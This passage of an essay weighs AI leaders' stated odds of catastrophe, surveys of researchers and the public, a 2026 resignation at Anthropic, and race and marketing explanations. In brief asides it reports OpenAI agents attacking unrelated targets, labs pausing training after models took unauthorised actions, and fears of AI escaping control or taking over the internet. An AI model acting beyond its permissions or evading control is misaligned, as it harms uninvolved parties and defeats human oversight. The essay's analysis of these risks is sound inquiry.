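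Musk's figure appears in *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025). Amodei gave his in an interview with Axios, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), posted his on X.

Only Hubinger's estimate specifies both who dies and by when. A 10% risk spread evenly over the decade is about 1% a year, roughly 100 times the highest annual risk of death that the British nuclear regulator tolerates from a plant. Amodei's phrase could also cover disasters that most people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship, so he could put the chance of things going very badly at 25% and the chance of extinction at 5% without contradicting himself.

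Reports of AI risk estimates often blur the differences between outcomes. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI. Axios gives his estimate of the chance of human extinction as 10% to 20%. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the same range for an AI-driven "catastrophe". *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) puts his estimate for the destruction of humanity at 10% to 50%.

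Other leaders give no figure for the danger, or hardly mention it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015. In 2023, he and Amodei both signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But Pillay also quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying that "the biggest risk could be missing out", and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI.

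Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a percentage from a senior researcher sounds like an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a good reason to doubt low estimates as much as high ones. Axios suggests that people inside AI laboratories may use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Under Hill's cautious rule, such uncertainty would be another reason to hold back.

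### September 2026

The argument over these figures reached the wider public on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they thought no rival would act as responsibly. Coxon therefore blamed something like misjudgement at OpenAI and competition at Anthropic.

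Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. He also said that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that fear of a race can start one.

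His account carried more weight because people still at Anthropic supported it. Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

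If Marks is right, AI companies differ from NASA, where managers thought the shuttle was far safer than engineers did. But his remark is an impression, and nobody has published a survey of AI companies' staff by rank. Coxon also claims, in the thread that ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces in part, that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press "to sound sensible". If so, their public statements understate what they believe.

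A few days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down for two reasons. First, AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, so its development could outpace people's ability to control it. Second, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

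Amodei proposed three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. The second, limits on the pace of progress, requires companies in democratic countries to coordinate. The third requires agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", while Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary.

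OpenAI's conduct was also mixed. In late August Altman admitted "some missteps" in an interview with TIME, summarised in ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). On 28 August, according to Nolan, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. A few days later Altman told Axios to expect "much, much, much more capable models" soon (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026) reports that he then argued for pacing in an interview with Fortune, accepted that AI could escape human control, and suggested that the leading companies were discussing collective action. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training to investigate incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions.

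### Two surveys of researchers

AI researchers also give substantial odds of disaster in surveys. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four of these surveys, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2022, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of advances in AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the third survey, which had 2,778 respondents in 2023. In the fourth, in 2024, over half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to Alexander.

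O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London got what looks like the opposite result. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. About 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk, fewer than mentioned malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or lost jobs (7%).

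The two results are compatible because estimating the probability of extinction is different from naming one's greatest worry. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 10% chance of happening some day may well name misinformation as her greatest worry if she is certain it will do harm this year.

Each question also biases the answers. Naming an outcome can make it seem more likely, as it did for the NATO officials in Friedman's survey. In Grace's 2022 survey, the typical answer rose from 5% to 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI, even though extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. An open question can make an outcome seem less likely, because people tend to overlook possibilities that nobody mentions, as the mechanics did with the incomplete diagram of car faults.

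How the London team sorted the answers matters less. The full table in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists existential risk at 3.4% of answers, alignment and control at 4.0%, advanced AI at 2.0% and disempowerment at 1.0%. Together they make up at most 10.4%, since one answer could fall into several categories. Even at that maximum, about nine in ten researchers named something else.

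The samples also differed. O'Donovan and colleagues invited people who had published AI papers, including those who apply AI in other sciences, and about 5% completed the survey. Grace's team recruited people who had published at leading conferences and journals, and found that most groups of researchers were about equally likely to respond. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking questions like Grace's treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. This is a fair reason not to read answers of 5% or 10% as measurements. But O'Donovan's open question can't replace Grace's questions, because a list of worries doesn't show how likely any of them is.

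### What the public expects

The London survey included some questions from British opinion polls, so its results can be compared with the public's views. 9% of researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28% of the British public in 2023. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, but those who worked in Britain gave similar answers to the rest.

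Researchers and the public agreed more about AI's harms than about its benefits. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the three most common ways AI might harm people's lives. But 36% of the public thought AI could not have a positive impact, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and others in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public.

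In the builder's formula, two people who agree about the danger and have the same attitude to risk can still reach opposite decisions if they expect different benefits. Suppose a researcher and a neighbour both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and its harm at 9. If the researcher values success at 1, her threshold is 10% and she would go ahead. If the neighbour expects a quarter of that benefit, his threshold is 2.7% and he would refuse.

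American polls show that many people consider extinction a real possibility, but not that they treat it as urgent. The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% thought extinction likely and included AI. People who thought extinction likely were therefore barely more inclined than other voters to rank AI as a top issue. Some may have used "likely" loosely or been thinking of the distant future, and others may doubt that their vote can affect it.

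In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, and worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS published this ten days after Coxon resigned, by which time his post had over 100 million views. An almost identical warning by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had about 6 million.

Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference. Many Americans had already turned against AI because of data centres and electricity prices. The attention may also have attracted more attention, in what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, where a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is no evidence that he is right.

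None of these results shows what probability of catastrophe the public would accept. People with almost any threshold could prefer slowing down. Someone who would accept at most 1% might want a delay because she thinks research can get the risk that low, while someone who would accept 20% might want one because he would lose little by waiting a year. Axios argues that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That is probably true, but some people expect more benefit from AI than from a single flight, and may accept more risk to get it.

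### Are the warnings marketing?

If leaders exaggerate the danger for profit, their stated probabilities don't reveal what they believe. The timing invites suspicion, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, with valuations for Anthropic of up to $2 trillion. Alexander describes three versions of the charge, in which the warnings serve to advertise how powerful the product is, to distract people from smaller harms that AI is already doing, or to persuade governments to let only a few large companies build it. In an Associated Press report, PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators made the milder charge that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

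Alexander replies that researchers with no company to promote are just as worried, and cites Grace's 2024 survey and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, who began campaigning about the danger. The survey's exact figures depend on how its questions were worded, but it shows that concern is common outside the companies. Alexander's better argument is that the leaders' concern is older than their companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the industry. Some people have also risked or given up money to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024, and Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares there would have vested, though he still owns part of OpenAI.

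This evidence makes it hard to believe that the leaders invented the danger, but people who sincerely believe in a danger can still propose rules that benefit themselves. Suppose a new law requires every developer to pay $50 million a year for audits. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.5% of it on audits, while a new rival with revenue of $100 million would spend half. An executive who supports the law because she wants to prevent a catastrophe would also be protecting her company from competition. Her stated p would still be a fair guide to what she believes, but critics would have good reason to check the details of the law.

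### High odds and confidence in control

If overconfidence simply means thinking that catastrophe is very unlikely, it doesn't explain the decisions of Musk or Amodei, whose estimates of the risk are higher than the typical answer in Grace's 2022 survey. It could still explain the decisions of leaders such as Nadella, who said he wasn't worried, but his remark shows only that he disagrees with the others, not that he is wrong.

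Leaders can state high odds of disaster and still be overconfident about their ability to reduce them. In TIME's *The Leadership Brief*, an interviewer reminded Altman that he had described the worst case as "lights out" for everyone. He answered, "We can manage this, I am confident about that", but added that success would require extreme vigilance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risks depend on how people build AI, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Yet two months earlier Hubinger had written that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

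Amodei is surely right that developers' choices affect the risk, but a leader may overestimate how much. Suppose a technology would carry a 25% risk without special precautions, and a leader would accept 10%. If she thinks her precautions will remove nine-tenths of the risk, she expects a 2.5% risk and builds the technology. If they remove only half, the risk is actually 12.5%, and by her own standard she should have refused. She could honestly state the 25% figure in public and still be making the kind of mistake that the second view describes. The AI researcher Max Tegmark told Pillay that some leaders were "falling prey to wishful thinking" about controlling superintelligence. To test this, someone would have to record how well leaders expect particular safety measures to work and compare those expectations with the results, which the embedded evaluators might now be able to do.

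The debate among experts also seems to be mostly about what will happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down arguments about AI on a popular podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. This suggests that risk perception divides the two camps more than risk attitude does. But the speakers left over 40% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two people who both call extinction unacceptable may also accept very different chances of it.

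### Trapped in a race, or willing to run it?

Leaders trapped in a race would be expected to keep building while asking for rules that bind everyone, and several have done so. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI. Altman and Amodei then both argued for a coordinated slowdown. In 2025 Amodei had told an interviewer that almost every decision he made was "balanced on the edge of a knife", because building too fast risked losing control of AI and building too slowly might let authoritarian countries win. These statements fit the models in which firms race even though they expect to end up worse off.

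But unlike the head of government in the earlier example, Amodei doesn't say he would prefer that nobody built the technology. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Only the first is about competition. He wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. A leader driven only by competition would continue even then, since stopping wouldn't make her rivals stop.

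So Amodei explains going ahead partly by competition and partly by the view that the gamble is worth taking. If AI brings enormous wealth and longer lives, a 25% chance of extinction would be acceptable under some of the calculations described earlier, but not under others. Amodei also thinks, however, that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. If so, going more slowly is a better gamble than going at full speed, even for someone who expects huge benefits, and the reason for not slowing down must be competition or the difficulty of agreeing on a pace.

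Anthropic also argues for taking part on the grounds that its presence makes the whole industry safer. Amodei says that rivals copy its safety practices, partly because they compete for the same recruits. If the chance of catastrophe were 25% without Anthropic and 23% with it, a leader who cared only about preventing catastrophe should take part, however bad the catastrophe would be and whatever her acceptance threshold. But Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If the extra speed added 3 percentage points, the chance would be 26% and the same leader should stay out. Nobody can measure either effect well, and a leader is poorly placed to judge how much safer her own company makes the world.

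The view that AI leaders accept more risk than other people is the hardest to test, because nobody has published measurements of their risk attitudes. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and would build even without rivals must think catastrophe less than three times as bad as success is good, which is a very bold judgement if catastrophe means extinction. However, if a rival is 90% likely to build an equally dangerous system anyway, and she would gain nothing from the rival's success, the same leader could think catastrophe almost 30 times as bad as success is good and still build.

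Resignations may make the remaining leaders bolder on average, even if nobody's attitude changes. Suppose ten senior researchers all put the risk at 10%, but half would accept at most 5% and half up to 15%. If the more cautious five resign, everyone left to run the company will accept the risk. Some people return, though. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and later gave even odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026.
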